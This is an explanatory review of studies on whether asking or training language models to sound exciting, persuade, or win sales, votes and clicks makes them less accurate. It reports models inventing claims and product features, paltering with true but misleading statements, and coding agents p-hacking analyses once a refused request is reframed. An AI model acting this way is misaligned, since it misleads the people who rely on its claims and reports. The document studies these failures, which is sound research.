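This was not a controlled comparison, because the journalists had whole papers and press releases to work from and weren't trying to restate one particular sentence. The team also kept only pairs that people had rated as close matches in content, which probably excluded some of the worst human exaggeration. Still, the comparison suggests that the models weren't simply reproducing the average habits of science journalists.

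Peters and Chin-Yee compared summaries of the same 100 medical articles by three models and by the experts who write *NEJM Journal Watch* for doctors. The odds of a broad conclusion were almost five times as high in the models' summaries as in the experts', which didn't differ significantly from the articles in this respect. But these experts have little reason to make a study sound exciting. University press officers have more, and Sumner and colleagues found that their releases often exaggerate. None of these results shows whether a model exaggerates more than a press officer given the same task.

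### Hype words and a calm headline

The press office of *Science* had its own writers judge whether ChatGPT Plus could write the summaries that the team sends to reporters. In *Can ChatGPT Help Science Writers?*, Eisenstadt (2025), who led the project, explains that testing began in December 2023. The test covered about 64 papers over a year, according to Grammar Girl's interview with Eisenstadt, *What a 'Science' magazine experiment says about the future of AI*. It is now mostly of historical interest because it ended before models that reason at length became available.

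The writers found that ChatGPT used "groundbreaking" so often that they asked it to stop, which was their only change to the prompts. This seems to have worked, since *Science journalists find ChatGPT is bad at summarizing scientific papers*, an Ars Technica article, reports that ChatGPT stopped overusing "groundbreaking" and "novel" when the prompts addressed the problem.

The more serious errors contained no hype words. One paper had found that a higher body mass index in childhood was correlated with schizophrenia. In The Last Word on Nothing's *Why Science's press team won't be using AI to write releases*, Eisenstadt recalls that ChatGPT proposed the headline "Childhood obesity increases schizophrenia risk, new study finds." The headline presents a correlation as a cause, and banning the word "groundbreaking" would not have prevented that. A user who removes the hype words from an exciting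 text may therefore trust it too soon.

The writers rated the summaries poorly, at a little over 2 out of 5 on average, and the office decided not to use ChatGPT for this work. But the writers knew which summaries came from ChatGPT, and they were comparing it with their own writing at a time when many people expected such programs to replace writers. Eisenstadt defends the decision not to hide the authorship on the grounds that only someone who had read the paper would notice that a summary left out the sample size or the fact that the study was in mice, and the writers were the ones who had read the papers.

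### Spin that survives simplification

In all these tests, a rewrite counts as good if it matches its source, even if the source contains spin. In *Caught in the Web of Words*, Yun, Zhang and colleagues (2025) studied what happens to spin in a rewrite. They used the 30 cancer abstracts from the 2014 trial on clinicians, with and without their spin.

Yun and colleagues had 22 models rewrite both versions in language suitable for a ten-year-old. Three other model runs, acting as judges, then rated from 0 to 10 how likely the treatment was to benefit patients. Depending on the judge, summaries of the abstracts with spin scored 2.5 to 4.3 points higher than summaries of those without it. The gap was about the same when the judges read the original abstracts, so simplifying them did not remove the spin. The researchers could not tell whether the models had added any spin.

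No patients read the summaries, and model judges may be a poor substitute for patients. When models rated the original abstracts, spin raised their scores for benefit by an average of 3.38 points, but it raised the clinicians' scores by only 0.71.

The models could often recognise spin when asked. Claude 3.5 Sonnet classified 97% of the abstracts correctly, although the average for all 22 models was 67%. When the researchers told the models to decide whether an abstract contained spin before rating the treatment, the effect of spin on the ratings fell from 3.38 points to 1.14. The same instruction helped less with a larger set of abstracts from other fields, for which GPT-4o had written the versions without spin. The researchers did not test whether the instruction would make the plain-language summaries more accurate.

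The remedy that worked for Belem and colleagues does not correct spin. A model that preserves the certainty of a misleading conclusion still repeats that conclusion, so a user would also have to ask whether the reported results support it.

### Changes under a request for grammar

In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) tested whether asking a model to correct a text can alter its claims. They used 86 essays on self-driving cars that university students had written in 2021. They gave three models the essays and an expert's feedback, and asked for revisions that ranged from expanding the text to correcting only the grammar.

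One student had concluded that the advantages of self-driving cars did not outweigh the disadvantages, so "perhaps" America was not ready for them. Under the grammar instruction, a Claude Haiku model reversed the comparison, writing that the drawbacks did not outweigh the benefits. The new sentence, which didn't make much sense, also dropped "perhaps" and added that the country wasn't ready "until we can implement them efficiently".

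To measure such changes across all the essays, Abdulhai and colleagues converted each text into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then calculated how much the numbers changed in revision. The models' revisions changed them more than the students' own revisions did, even when the models were told to make minimal edits or correct the grammar. But the numbers also depend on style, and some of the expert feedback concerned content, which could justify changes beyond grammar. The essays were also opinion pieces, with no research paper to check them against.

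The models also made the language more emotional. When asked for a general revision, with no request for a livelier tone, they increased the density of positive words by 37% to 54% and of negative words by 24% to 38%. The students' own revisions mostly changed the density of each type by less than 5%.

Experimenters who compare an exciting rewrite with a plain one also need to compare each with the original, because the plain version may already be more emotional and more certain than the source. Even if the exciting version contained no more errors than the plain one, both could still overstate the research.

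## Does asking a model to persuade, or to look for good news, make it less accurate?

A model that rewrites a research finding has a source to follow, but a model asked to win an argument usually has to supply the facts itself, which gives it more chances to get them wrong or make them up. Persuasion and excitement often go together, though a lawyer can argue a case in a flat voice, and nobody in the experiments below asked for an exciting tone. A company might also ask a model to find the good news in its sleep app trial, and researchers have tested a very similar request.

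### Arguing about politics

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) tested 19 language models on 707 political issues with 76,977 adults in the UK. Participants rated their agreement with a political position from 0 to 100. Most then chatted for an average of nine minutes with a model instructed to persuade them, and rated the position again. A control group had no persuasive conversation.

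Each model received one of eight prompts at random. The basic prompt was only an instruction to be as persuasive as possible. Others added a strategy, such as telling stories, appealing to the person's moral values, or presenting plenty of facts and evidence. The prompt to use facts worked best, moving opinions by 10.6 points on average, compared with 8.3 for the basic prompt. The prompt to appeal to moral values did worse than the basic one.

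The team used GPT-4o to pick out every checkable claim, 466,769 in all, and a version of GPT-4o with web search to rate each one's accuracy from 0 to 100. The average was 77, and 81% of the claims scored above 50, the threshold for counting as accurate. Two professional fact-checkers also rated 198 of the messages, and their scores had a correlation of 0.84 with the automated scores. Those messages all came from one version of GPT-4o, so this check doesn't show how reliable the automated scores are for other models.

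The prompt that persuaded best also lowered accuracy in the most persuasive models.

| Share of claims rated accurate | Told to use facts and evidence | Other prompts |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, March 2025 version | 62% | 78% |
| GPT-4.5, second experiment | 56% | 70% |
| GPT-4.5, third experiment | 72% | 82% |

For an older version of GPT-4o, from August 2024, the drop was significantly smaller.

The models also made many more factual claims when prompted to use facts. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation with this prompt and fewer than 10 with the others. Someone talking to it would therefore have seen roughly nine or ten inaccurate claims instead of about two.

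The request for good evidence produced worse evidence, possibly because the model ran out of strong facts on its side and moved on to weaker or made-up ones. The same might happen if the sleep app company demanded five thrilling reasons to download the app. Hackenburg and colleagues did not test this explanation. A simple way to start would be to compare the accuracy of early and late claims in each conversation.

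The team told all the models to persuade. Without models told only to inform on the same issues, the experiments can't show whether persuasion itself lowers accuracy. The results compare one way of persuading with others, and the loss of accuracy came from the demand for facts. Storytelling, probably the closest of the eight strategies to a livelier tone, was among the other prompts, which had higher accuracy on average.

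### Did the false claims do the persuading?

Anyone who wants a persuasive text has a reason to tolerate false claims if they persuade better than true ones. But if false claims only accompany a larger number of claims, a user could hope to remove them and lose little persuasiveness. Hackenburg and colleagues looked in two ways for evidence of which is the case.

They told one model, Llama 3.1 405B, to use fabricated information. Its share of inaccurate claims was 2.5 percentage points higher than with the ordinary prompt to use facts, but it was no more persuasive. Its estimated persuasive effect was 0.7 points lower, a difference that could be due to chance. This is a weak test because the share of inaccurate claims rose so little.

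When the team compared all the conditions, each additional claim per conversation went with a further shift in opinion of about 0.3 points. After adjusting for the total number of claims, they found that conditions with more inaccurate claims were not significantly more persuasive. They cautiously conclude that the false claims were more likely a by-product than a reason people changed their minds.

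False claims can do harm even as a by-product. Participants couldn't easily check a figure in the middle of a chat, so a false claim may have persuaded them about as well as a true one. The evidence suggests only that false claims weren't more persuasive than true ones.

The researchers also picked out the 500 conversations that they expected to be most persuasive, given the model, prompt and training. These contained 22.1 checkable claims on average, 29.7% of them inaccurate, compared with 5.6 claims and 16.0% across all conversations. That is about 6.6 errors per conversation instead of 0.9. At a 16% error rate, 22.1 claims would have contained about 3.5 errors, so a little under half of the increase came from making more claims and the rest from a higher error rate.

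### Training for persuasion

Hackenburg and colleagues also tried to make the models more persuasive by training a scoring model on 56,283 conversations to predict how much a reply would change someone's opinion. The chatbot then wrote at least 12 replies at each turn, and the participant saw only the one with the highest predicted effect. With two Llama models, this raised persuasion by 2.3 points and lowered the share of accurate claims by 2.2 points.

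Fine-tuning the same models on about 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations raised accuracy by 4.9 points and hardly changed persuasion. Selecting each reply for its persuasive effect, by contrast, slightly reduced accuracy.

OpenAI's own training had a much larger effect. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o was 3.5 points more persuasive than the August 2024 version, and its share of accurate claims was 12.5 points lower. Hackenburg and colleagues assume that the two versions are the same size and differ only in their later training. Outsiders don't know what OpenAI changed, so they can't attribute the difference to tone.

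The loss of accuracy may be avoidable. *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (2026) reports that models learned substantially more misleading tactics when training rewarded them only for changing beliefs, whether honestly or not. Such a reward is similar to one for sales or votes. When the researchers combined guidance on strategy, a better starting point and a reward that took honesty into account, the models became both better behaved and more persuasive.

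### A persuader that told the truth

In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (2024), Costello, Pennycook and Rand had GPT-4 Turbo argue with people who believed in a conspiracy theory. Their belief fell considerably, and the effect lasted at least two months. A professional fact-checker examined a sample of 128 of the model's claims and rated 127 (99.2%) true and one misleading.

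So a model can be very persuasive and almost entirely accurate, but in this experiment it was usually arguing for the truth. Jones and Bergen (2024), in *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics*, note that its success may be partly due to its knowledge of obscure versions of conspiracy theories and of the arguments against them. A model has plenty of accurate material to use against the claim that the moon landing was faked. It may have much less when it has to defend an assigned position on taxes or housing.

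In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) asked participants to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about. GPT-4o then argued either for or against it, with prompts that allowed it to lie. A separate fact-check classified 91% of the theories as false.

The model persuaded people about equally well whether it argued for or against the conspiracy, but it made about five times as many false claims when it argued for it. A claim counts as false if the fact-checking program scored it below 40 out of 100. In another experiment, the researchers told the model to "always use accurate and truthful arguments". The table shows the results of both experiments.

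| GPT-4o | Lying allowed | Told to be truthful |
|---|---|---|
| False claims, arguing for the conspiracy | 22.8% | 5.9% |
| False claims, arguing against it | 4.5% | 4.0% |
| Change in belief, arguing for it | 11.9 points | 4.6 points |
| Change in belief, arguing against it | 12.9 points | 11.0 points |

The model's accuracy therefore depended heavily on whether the facts supported what it had to argue. Asking a model to sound exciting may likewise make it less accurate when the finding is too dull for the tone.

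Telling the model to be truthful made it only slightly less persuasive when it argued against a conspiracy. When it was told to argue for one, it failed to do so in about 15% of conversations, often because it started presenting accurate information and ended up arguing against the conspiracy. When it did argue for the conspiracy, it was only 64% as persuasive as it had been without the instruction to be truthful.

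This is a much better result than Peters and Chin-Yee got when they told models to avoid inaccuracies, perhaps because a made-up document about a conspiracy is more obviously false than an overly broad conclusion. The truthful version of GPT-4o also only had to be more accurate than a model that was allowed to lie. An ordinary request for exciting text doesn't give that permission, so the same instruction might improve accuracy less.

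### Newer models

Costello, Pelrine and colleagues repeated the experiment with four of the most advanced models at the time, again allowing them to invent evidence. When the models were told to promote a conspiracy, 88.6% of Gemini 3 Pro's claims were false, as were 82.1% of Grok 4's and 40.7% of Claude Opus 4.6's. The figure for GPT-5.2 was 3.6%, mainly because it argued against the conspiracy in most conversations, whatever its instructions.

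These differences show how readily each model lied when a user allowed it, but not how often it would state a falsehood without being asked to. Newer models have replaced all four.

*Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026), a study of openness about persuasion, gives a better idea of what a recent model does without permission to lie. Its persuasive chatbot made almost three times as many claims per message as the average in the experiments of Hackenburg and colleagues, yet 95.7% of its claims scored above the accuracy threshold. The researchers suggest that newer models may be able to supply more information without the loss of accuracy seen in 2025, but they note that they tested one model at one time.

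### Informing instead of persuading

Asking a model to persuade may not be necessary to change people's minds. In Costello, Pennycook and Rand's *Just the Facts* (2026), 1,290 people who believed in a conspiracy theory talked to GPT-4 under different instructions. Belief fell by 10.9 points on a 100-point scale when the model was told to persuade with reasons and evidence, and by 11.6 points when it was told to inform people without persuading them. The model used about as much factual rebuttal in both cases, but did much less to build rapport when told to inform.

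A third group talked with a model that had to persuade without evidence or reasoned argument. It used stories, analogies and appeals to feeling, and belief fell by only 3.8 points. Lively language was therefore a poor substitute for facts, at least with conspiracy theories. Selling a sleep app is a different task, and the people who wrote product reviews for Rocklage and colleagues evidently expected emotional words to help.

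The number of claims mattered less here than in the political experiments. In one version, the researchers told the model to keep its replies as short as possible while still being persuasive. It made about a third fewer claims, 17.7 per conversation instead of 26.2, and belief fell by 13.8 points, if anything more than before. The experiment could reliably detect only differences of at least about six or seven points, so the shorter replies may have been slightly less persuasive. The team sorted the claims by type, which doesn't show how many were true, but making fewer claims leaves fewer chances for error.

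### True statements that mislead

The truthful version of GPT-4o still made people believe conspiracy theories a little more. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues call its technique *paltering*, which means using true statements to create a false impression. The model stressed suggestive facts, left out context, or put two true claims side by side so that they seemed to support a false conclusion. Even in the quarter of conversations where its claims were most accurate, belief rose by about five points.

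Omission is also hard to score. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) describes experiments in which people and language models tried to persuade others of an answer. The models made false statements about as often as people did, in 51% of conversations compared with 49%. They made technically true but misleading statements more often, in 37% of conversations compared with 25%, though judges agreed less about these statements than about any other category. People and models almost never relied on misleading statements alone (51 of 3,563 conversations), so such statements may matter more when a model has been told not to lie.

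### Asking for the good news

In the persuasion experiments, the models could choose their own facts. In *Reporting Under Pressure*, Balani and Panda (2026) instead gave a model a fixed summary of a study's results and asked what the study showed, which is closer to the sleep app company's request. They scored changes in tone separately from changes in the conclusion.

They wrote four summaries. One reported a real effect. Another reported a difference that was *confounded*, meaning that something else explained it, in this case the length of the responses. The other two reported null results, meaning no significant effect. One was a clear null from a study of 120 observations, large enough to have found an effect. The other was an *underpowered* null from a study of only 24, too small to show whether there was an effect.

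Each summary came with one of four instructions: to describe the results neutrally, to be completely honest about them, to be "as brutally critical as possible", or to search for any sign of a positive result and be "highly persuasive" in presenting it. None of the instructions called for false statements. The model wrote 30 reports for each combination of summary and instruction, 480 in all. A model judge then compared each report with the correct interpretation and recorded whether the conclusion was wrong and whether only the tone had changed.

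| Results in the summary | Neutral request: wrong conclusion | Positive request: wrong conclusion | Positive request: changed tone | Critical request: wrong conclusion | Critical request: changed tone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real effect | 0% | 3% | 47% | 97% | 100% |
| Confounded | 0% | 0% | 13% | 0% | 83% |
| Clear null | 0% | 0% | 90% | 7% | 100% |
| Underpowered null | 3% | 100% | 97% | 70% | 100% |

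When the result was clearly null, asking for a persuasive positive reading changed the tone of 27 of the 30 reports but did not change the conclusion of any report.

On the underpowered null, the same request produced a wrong conclusion in all 30 reports. Most of the reports correctly declined to claim a positive effect and mentioned the small sample, but then described the result as a clean or credible null, which the study was too small to support. They inflated the evidence for no effect, even though the user wanted good news.

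When asked for harsh criticism, the model rejected the real effect in 29 of 30 reports, for reasons such as the sample size or the suspicious similarity of the results across tasks. The positive request produced one wrong conclusion from the same data. Balani and Panda write that nearly all the wrong conclusions came from two combinations, harsh criticism of the real effect and the positive request on the underpowered null, but their figures imply that these account for 59 of 88. Another 21 came from harsh criticism of the underpowered null.

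The model never misread the confounded result, whatever the request. The summary flagged every group of tasks as failing the check for response length, which may have made the right answer obvious.

Lost hedges can't fully explain the wrong conclusions. For the underpowered null, the positive request and the request for honesty both cut the average number of hedges from 6.8 to 1.6, but 100% of the positive reports reached a wrong conclusion, compared with only 13% of the reports asked to be honest. The harsh reports on the real effect had the most hedges, 9.6 on average, and nearly all of those reports were wrong.

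### How far to trust these figures

Balani and Panda don't name the model they tested or the one that judged it, and they report no check of the judge against human readers. The judge also marked at least 29 of the 30 positive reports on the underpowered null both as having a wrong conclusion and as differing only in tone, which is contradictory. The tone figures are easier to interpret where the conclusions were right, as with the clear null.

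Even there, the tone may not have been cheerful. The researchers used a separate judging prompt to find reports that made a result sound better than the data allowed, and it flagged only 5 of the 480. So at least 22 of the 27 changed-tone reports on the clear null were not too positive by that standard. The model may have described the null result with unusual emphasis, or the two judging prompts may have been inconsistent.

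The experiment also used only one summary for each kind of result, so all 480 reports were based on four summaries. A summary of a different underpowered study might produce an error rate far below 100%.

### Agents that run the analysis

Coding agents, which are models that write and run programs, can do a statistical analysis as well as describe it. That lets them also find good news by *p-hacking*, which means trying many versions of an analysis and reporting the one that looks best.

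Asher, Malzahn and colleagues (2026), in *Do Claude Code and Codex p-Hack?*, gave two coding agents the data from four published political science studies that had found little or no effect. According to Balani and Panda's summary, the agents refused direct requests for significant findings, calling them scientific misconduct, and their estimates stayed stable. But when the researchers described trying different analyses as a way to report uncertainty, both agents searched through them systematically and the estimates grew. They grew more when the study's design left more choices open.

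In *AI Coding Agents in Social Science*, Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2026) had Claude Code and Codex test whether immigration reduces public support for social policy. With a neutral prompt, 10% of Claude Code's reports supported the hypothesis. When it was told to select supportive findings, 90% did, although its estimates were essentially the same. It changed its conclusion by leaving out the rule for drawing one from the estimates, such as how many had to be significant.

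The instruction did not flip Codex's verdicts in the same way. Telling the agents that the researcher opposed immigration changed their choice of methods but not their overall estimates or verdicts. Where verdicts flipped, the cause was the explicit request for supportive results, which is stronger than a request for an upbeat summary.

It is hard to predict when an agent will refuse to select favourable results. *Inference after coding agents* (2026) reports that advanced agents refused in one setting and p-hacked up to 100% of their analyses in another. The paper proposes rerunning the agent on many smaller samples of the data, estimating how much more often it chooses an analysis when the result looks good, and correcting the reported statistics for that selection.

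## Does rewarding a model for sales, votes or clicks teach it to deceive?

An instruction to persuade affects one conversation, but a company can also train a model to persuade. It can show people the model's advertisements, record which ones lead to sales, and train the model to write more like those. If advertisements with false claims sell better than those without, this training will make false claims more common, even though nobody asked for them.

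### Two pitches for one app

Suppose a model writes two pitches for the sleep app:

- "Your evenings are about to get so much better! Pick a soundscape, lie back and drift off."
- "Your evenings are about to get so much better! Pick a soundscape, drift off and let our smart alarm wake you gently."

The two pitches are about equally lively, but the second promises an alarm that the app doesn't have. Buyers who see only the pitches can't know that, so the sales figures look the same whether or not the alarm exists. An app with an alarm sounds more useful, so the second pitch will probably sell better, and the company will train the model on that pitch.

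The false pitch doesn't need a large advantage. Let *f* be the share of the model's pitches that contain an invented feature, and *w* the chance that such a pitch beats an honest one. If the company pairs pitches at random and keeps the winners, the share of false pitches among them is

*f*² + 2*f*(1 − *f*)*w*

The first term covers pairs in which both pitches are false, and the second covers pairs with one of each. With made-up values of 2% for *f* and 60% for *w*, the share rises to 2.4%. If the trained model reproduces that share and the company repeats the process ten times, the share reaches about 11%. But it stays the same if *w* is exactly 50% and falls if *w* is lower, so the argument depends on how often buyers choose the false pitch.

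### Headlines trained on popularity

Researchers rewarded models for popularity before ChatGPT existed. In *Clickbait?* (2019), Xu, Wu and colleagues trained a scoring model to recognise headlines that had drawn many comments, then used its scores to reward a headline generator. Training the generator only to maximise its score produced unnatural phrases, so they combined the reward with ordinary training on headlines.

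*Attractive or Faithful?* (Song, Shuai and colleagues, 2020) rewarded a headline-writing model for both predicted popularity and overlap with the real headline. People preferred to click on its headlines over an earlier system's in 63% of comparisons, and found the two systems' headlines relevant about equally often. This is only mildly reassuring, because a relevant headline can still misreport the event.

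In *Hooks in the Headline* (2020), Jin, Jin and colleagues trained a generator on 500,000 clickbait headlines without using any popularity score. Three raters gave its headlines 9.29 out of 10 for attraction and 5.83 for relevance. Headlines from a plain generator scored 8.47 for attraction and 6.21 for relevance. Human journalists' headlines scored 5.89 for relevance, so the clickbait generator's were only slightly less relevant than theirs.

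### Simulated buyers, voters and readers

El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, tested whether training for success makes models deceptive. Two small models, Qwen3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B, wrote sales pitches from Amazon product descriptions, campaign speeches from biographies of US congressional candidates, and social media posts from news articles. Each of the three tasks had 1,024 sources for training and another 1,024 for testing.

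GPT-4o mini served as the audience by playing 20 characters, including Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz* and a bitter actor from the film *Galaxy Quest*. Each character compared two texts, commented on them, and chose which product to buy, candidate to support or post to like.

El and Zou trained the models in two ways. In *rejection fine-tuning*, they fine-tuned the model on the text that most of the characters preferred and the reasoning the model had written before it. In *text feedback*, they also trained the model to predict the characters' comments, which can show what parts of a text worked.

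GPT-4o then checked the texts for deception. In speeches and posts, it counted any number or statistic that wasn't in the source as "disinformation". This narrow test of faithfulness misses invented features and wrongly flags true figures that the model writing the text had learned in training. In sales pitches, GPT-4o checked whether the text encouraged or played down practices likely to count as unfair or deceptive, a standard taken from US consumer law. Human labels matched GPT-4o's on 18 of 20 examples for each of these three tests.

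### The numbers behind the percentages

El and Zou report that a 6.3% rise in sales came with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, a 4.9% rise in vote share with 22.3% more disinformation, and a 7.5% rise in social media engagement with 188.6% more disinformation.

The gains in sales, votes and engagement come from head-to-head contests between the trained and untrained models. The 6.3% means that the trained model's pitches won 56.3% of the simulated choices, where 50% would be a tie. The increases in deception are relative to rates that were often very low. The sales figures come from two training methods and the election figures from two models, so the table matches each gain with the deception found in the same trained model.

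| Task | Model and training | Choices won | Deceptive texts before | Deceptive texts after | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Qwen, rejection fine-tuning | 50.1% | 0.91% | 1.43% | +57.1% |
| Sales | Qwen, text feedback | 50.5% | 0.91% | 1.27% | +39.6% |
| Sales | Llama, rejection fine-tuning | 56.3% | 2.28% | 2.41% | +5.7% |
| Sales | Llama, text feedback | 55.9% | 2.28% | 2.60% | +14.0% |
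| Elections | Qwen, rejection fine-tuning | 52.4% | 5.70% | 6.97% | +22.3% |
| Elections | Qwen, text feedback | 53.0% | 5.70% | 7.23% | +26.8% |
| Elections | Llama, rejection fine-tuning | 54.2% | 5.08% | 6.41% | +26.2% |
| Elections | Llama, text feedback | 54.9% | 5.08% | 6.41% | +26.2% |
| Social media | Qwen, rejection fine-tuning | 55.4% | 1.66% | 3.97% | +139.2% |
| Social media | Qwen, text feedback | 57.5% | 1.66% | 4.79% | +188.6% |
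| Social media | Llama, rejection fine-tuning | 52.8% | 7.78% | 6.64% | −14.7% |
| Social media | Llama, text feedback | 52.4% | 7.78% | 5.53% | −28.9% |

The largest increase is also the most convincing. The number of Qwen's posts with unsupported figures rose from about 17 to 49 out of 1,024, and the count hardly varied when GPT-4o judged the posts three times.

The 14.0% increase in deceptive marketing is a much weaker result. It amounts to about three more pitches out of 1,024, and it comes entirely from one of GPT-4o's three rounds of judging. In the other two rounds, GPT-4o flagged 2.54% of the pitches as deceptive both before and after training.

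In two other results, deception and success did not increase together. Llama's posts became more popular while containing fewer unsupported numbers, and Qwen's sales pitches became more deceptive but won almost no extra customers. El and Zou compared the fine-tuned models only with models that hadn't been fine-tuned, so some of the change may come from fine-tuning itself. Fine-tuning a model on pitches chosen at random, rather than by audience preference, would show how much.

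The results also depended on the audience. El and Zou repeated the experiment with characters described only by age, sex, education, income and whether they lived in a city. The trained models again won more often, and deceptive marketing rose by 18.0% on average. But unsupported numbers in campaign speeches didn't increase on average, and they became less common in social media posts from three of the four trained models.

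### Told to stay truthful

All the models had instructions to be accurate. They had to keep each sales pitch true to the product description, and each speech true to the biography "while making it as compelling as possible". For posts, they had to aim for the most likes while "staying faithful to the facts".

These instructions didn't prevent the increases. They may have made the increases smaller, but El and Zou didn't train any models without the instructions, so we can't tell.

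One of their examples shows how small a departure from the facts can be. The product was a case for a Garmin watch, and neither its description nor the untrained model mentioned the material. After rejection fine-tuning, the model wrote that the case was made from "high-quality materials", which is close to puffery. After text feedback, it wrote that the material was soft, flexible silicone, an invented detail that could easily help sell the case.

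In another example, a news article reported that at least 78 people had died in a bombing in Pakistan. The model trained with text feedback wrote that the bomb killed 80.

### An assistant trained to please shoppers

A model can also learn from how satisfied its users are. In *Machine Bullshit*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) studied shopping assistants based on Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B before and after this preference training. They take the word "bullshit" from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, who used it for speech that, unlike a lie, is indifferent to the truth.

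In their main experiment, a shopper wanted a certain feature, and the researchers controlled what information the assistant had about the cheapest product. Before training, Llama 3 8B described the product as having the feature in 20.9% of cases where it had no information, and 11.8% where its information showed the feature was missing. After training for immediate satisfaction, these rates rose to 84.5% and 67.9%.

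Liang and colleagues also tested whether the assistant had become confused about the facts. They asked it multiple-choice questions and used the probability it gave to each answer as a measure of its belief. Their "Bullshit Index" compares these beliefs with the model's statements:

Bullshit Index = 1 − |*r*|

Here *r* is the correlation between the probability the model gives a statement and whether it asserts the statement. The index is near 0 both for an honest model, which has a correlation near 1, and for a model that consistently asserts the opposite of what it believes, which has a correlation near −1. The index is near 1 for a model whose statements are unrelated to its beliefs. Training raised the index by 0.285, and the researchers conclude that the model's beliefs were still mostly accurate but its statements reflected them less.

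A model judge also sorted the misleading language into four categories. The table shows how much each category increased in the shopping test and in a broader test with 100 kinds of assistant. The last column shows how each category affected the value of the shopper's purchase after training. Negative numbers mean a worse purchase.

| Category | Meaning | Increase, shopping | Increase, broader test | Effect on purchase |
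|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty rhetoric | Flowery language without substance | 39.8% | 9.4% | 0.08 |
| Weasel words | Vague qualifiers that avoid a firm statement | 26.8% | 9.9% | 0.04 |
| Paltering | True statements that mislead | 57.8% | 7.9% | −0.89 |
| Unverified claims | Confident claims without evidence | 55.6% | 9.4% | −0.53 |

Empty rhetoric, roughly what we have called puffery, didn't make purchases significantly worse. Paltering did the most damage, and its effect, −0.49 before training, nearly doubled afterward. An investment adviser palters, for example, by mentioning a fund's strong past returns but leaving out its high risk. According to *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026), such statements may be especially hard to counter because fact-checkers can't flag a technically accurate claim.

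The "weasel words" category is questionable because its example, "Studies suggest our product may help improve results in some cases", could be an accurate claim about the sleep app. An increase in weasel words may therefore include some appropriate caution. The human raters also agreed very little about what belonged in each category, although the model judge matched the majority's answer 70% to 90% of the time.

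### A juror who is hard to convince

The closest follow-up from 2026 is *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, which also used a simulated audience. Two Qwen3 models acted as prosecutors in historical trials from London's Old Bailey, and another model played the juror. Each case had a fixed list of evidence, so any other evidence the prosecutors cited was invented. The reward was essentially the increase in the juror's belief that the defendant should be convicted.

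When a juror started at 10%, the larger prosecutor raised this belief to an average of 47% before training and 96% after. Invented claims rose from about one per trial to more than six. The models also invented more when selling a house, although they had trained only on trials.

The smaller prosecutor used false information in 73% of trials after training with an undecided juror, and in nearly all of them after training with the sceptical one. This fits the idea that models invent more when honest material isn't enough for the task.

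Trials with invented evidence also tended to produce larger changes in belief, even after the researchers allowed for differences between cases and prompts. So did trials with some honest tactics, such as logical argument. The models could have improved by honest means alone, but the reward did not depend on whether their tactics were honest.

Unlike the shopping assistants, these models became worse at recognising falsehoods, with later versions more likely to answer yes when the researchers asked whether the invented claims were true. Even after the researchers taught them to spot inventions almost perfectly, the models used misleading and coercive tactics nearly as often. Listing permitted and forbidden tactics in the prompt helped at first, but the effect faded as training continued.

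The same model played the juror and counted the inventions, so its blind spots could have affected both the reward and the results.

### Would real audiences punish false claims?

Simulated buyers never receive the product, so they can't discover that a watch case advertised as silicone is made of something else. El and Zou acknowledge that real users may know more and penalise false claims, which could reduce deception. Simulated people may also be too easy to please. In *PRISM-X* (2026), simulated users were more sycophantic than the models, which were themselves more sycophantic than the real people they talked to.

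El and Zou tested part of this objection by showing people pairs of descriptions of 49 products. People preferred the trained Llama's description to the untrained model's in 520 of 925 choices (56.2%), close to the simulated buyers' 55.9%. The true uncertainty is larger than the researchers calculated, because they treated the choices as independent even though only 38 people made them. More importantly, these people didn't receive the products either, so the test doesn't show whether they would still have liked the false descriptions once the products arrived.

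Whether an audience can punish a false claim depends partly on when the company measures success. Readers click before they have seen the product, so a reward for clicks can't reflect their later disappointment unless they see another advertisement from the same company. A reward for sales minus refunds would penalise the missing alarm, but probably not an exaggerated benefit that buyers can't measure. Voters may wait years to find out whether a promise was empty, and many will never check a statistic.

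*Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Nikulkov and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that Meta trained to rewrite advertisements, using data on real clicks. Meta first trained a scoring model on past advertisements that differed only in their text, to predict which version would get more clicks. It then rewarded the writing model for high scores. In a ten-week trial with 34,849 advertisers in early 2024, about 3.3% of views led to a click, compared with 3.1% for a model trained to imitate good advertisements.

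The main results include no measure of accuracy, so we don't know whether the extra clicks came from better writing or bolder claims. Advertisers had to select each text before it ran, and they would presumably notice if it claimed a feature their product lacked, but they had less reason to reject a flattering exaggeration.

The best evidence from real audiences still comes from the political experiments of Hackenburg and colleagues. In those experiments, choosing replies for their predicted effect on opinions lowered the share of accurate claims by 2.2 percentage points, a much smaller loss than in the simulated trials.

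In *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion*, Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues (2026) tested trained models on 835 people. They fine-tuned a version of Llama 3.1 8B on persuasive arguments, then trained it further to prefer the arguments that had changed readers' minds more. The fine-tuning increased the model's effect on attitudes by 0.30 standard deviations, while the further training added only 0.03, which could be due to chance. They didn't measure accuracy, but the result suggests that training on real people's reactions doesn't always make a model more persuasive.

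### Success is not excitement

Only some of the early headline generators aimed for a sensational or clickbait style, and we can learn little about accuracy from those studies. The later experiments aimed for success with an audience, and none of them asked for an exciting tone or measured how exciting the texts were. A model might succeed by sounding calm and expert, or by adding useful details in flat prose. The results show how training could produce a model that already tends to add attractive claims before anyone asks it for a particular tone, but they don't show that asking for excitement makes a model deceptive.

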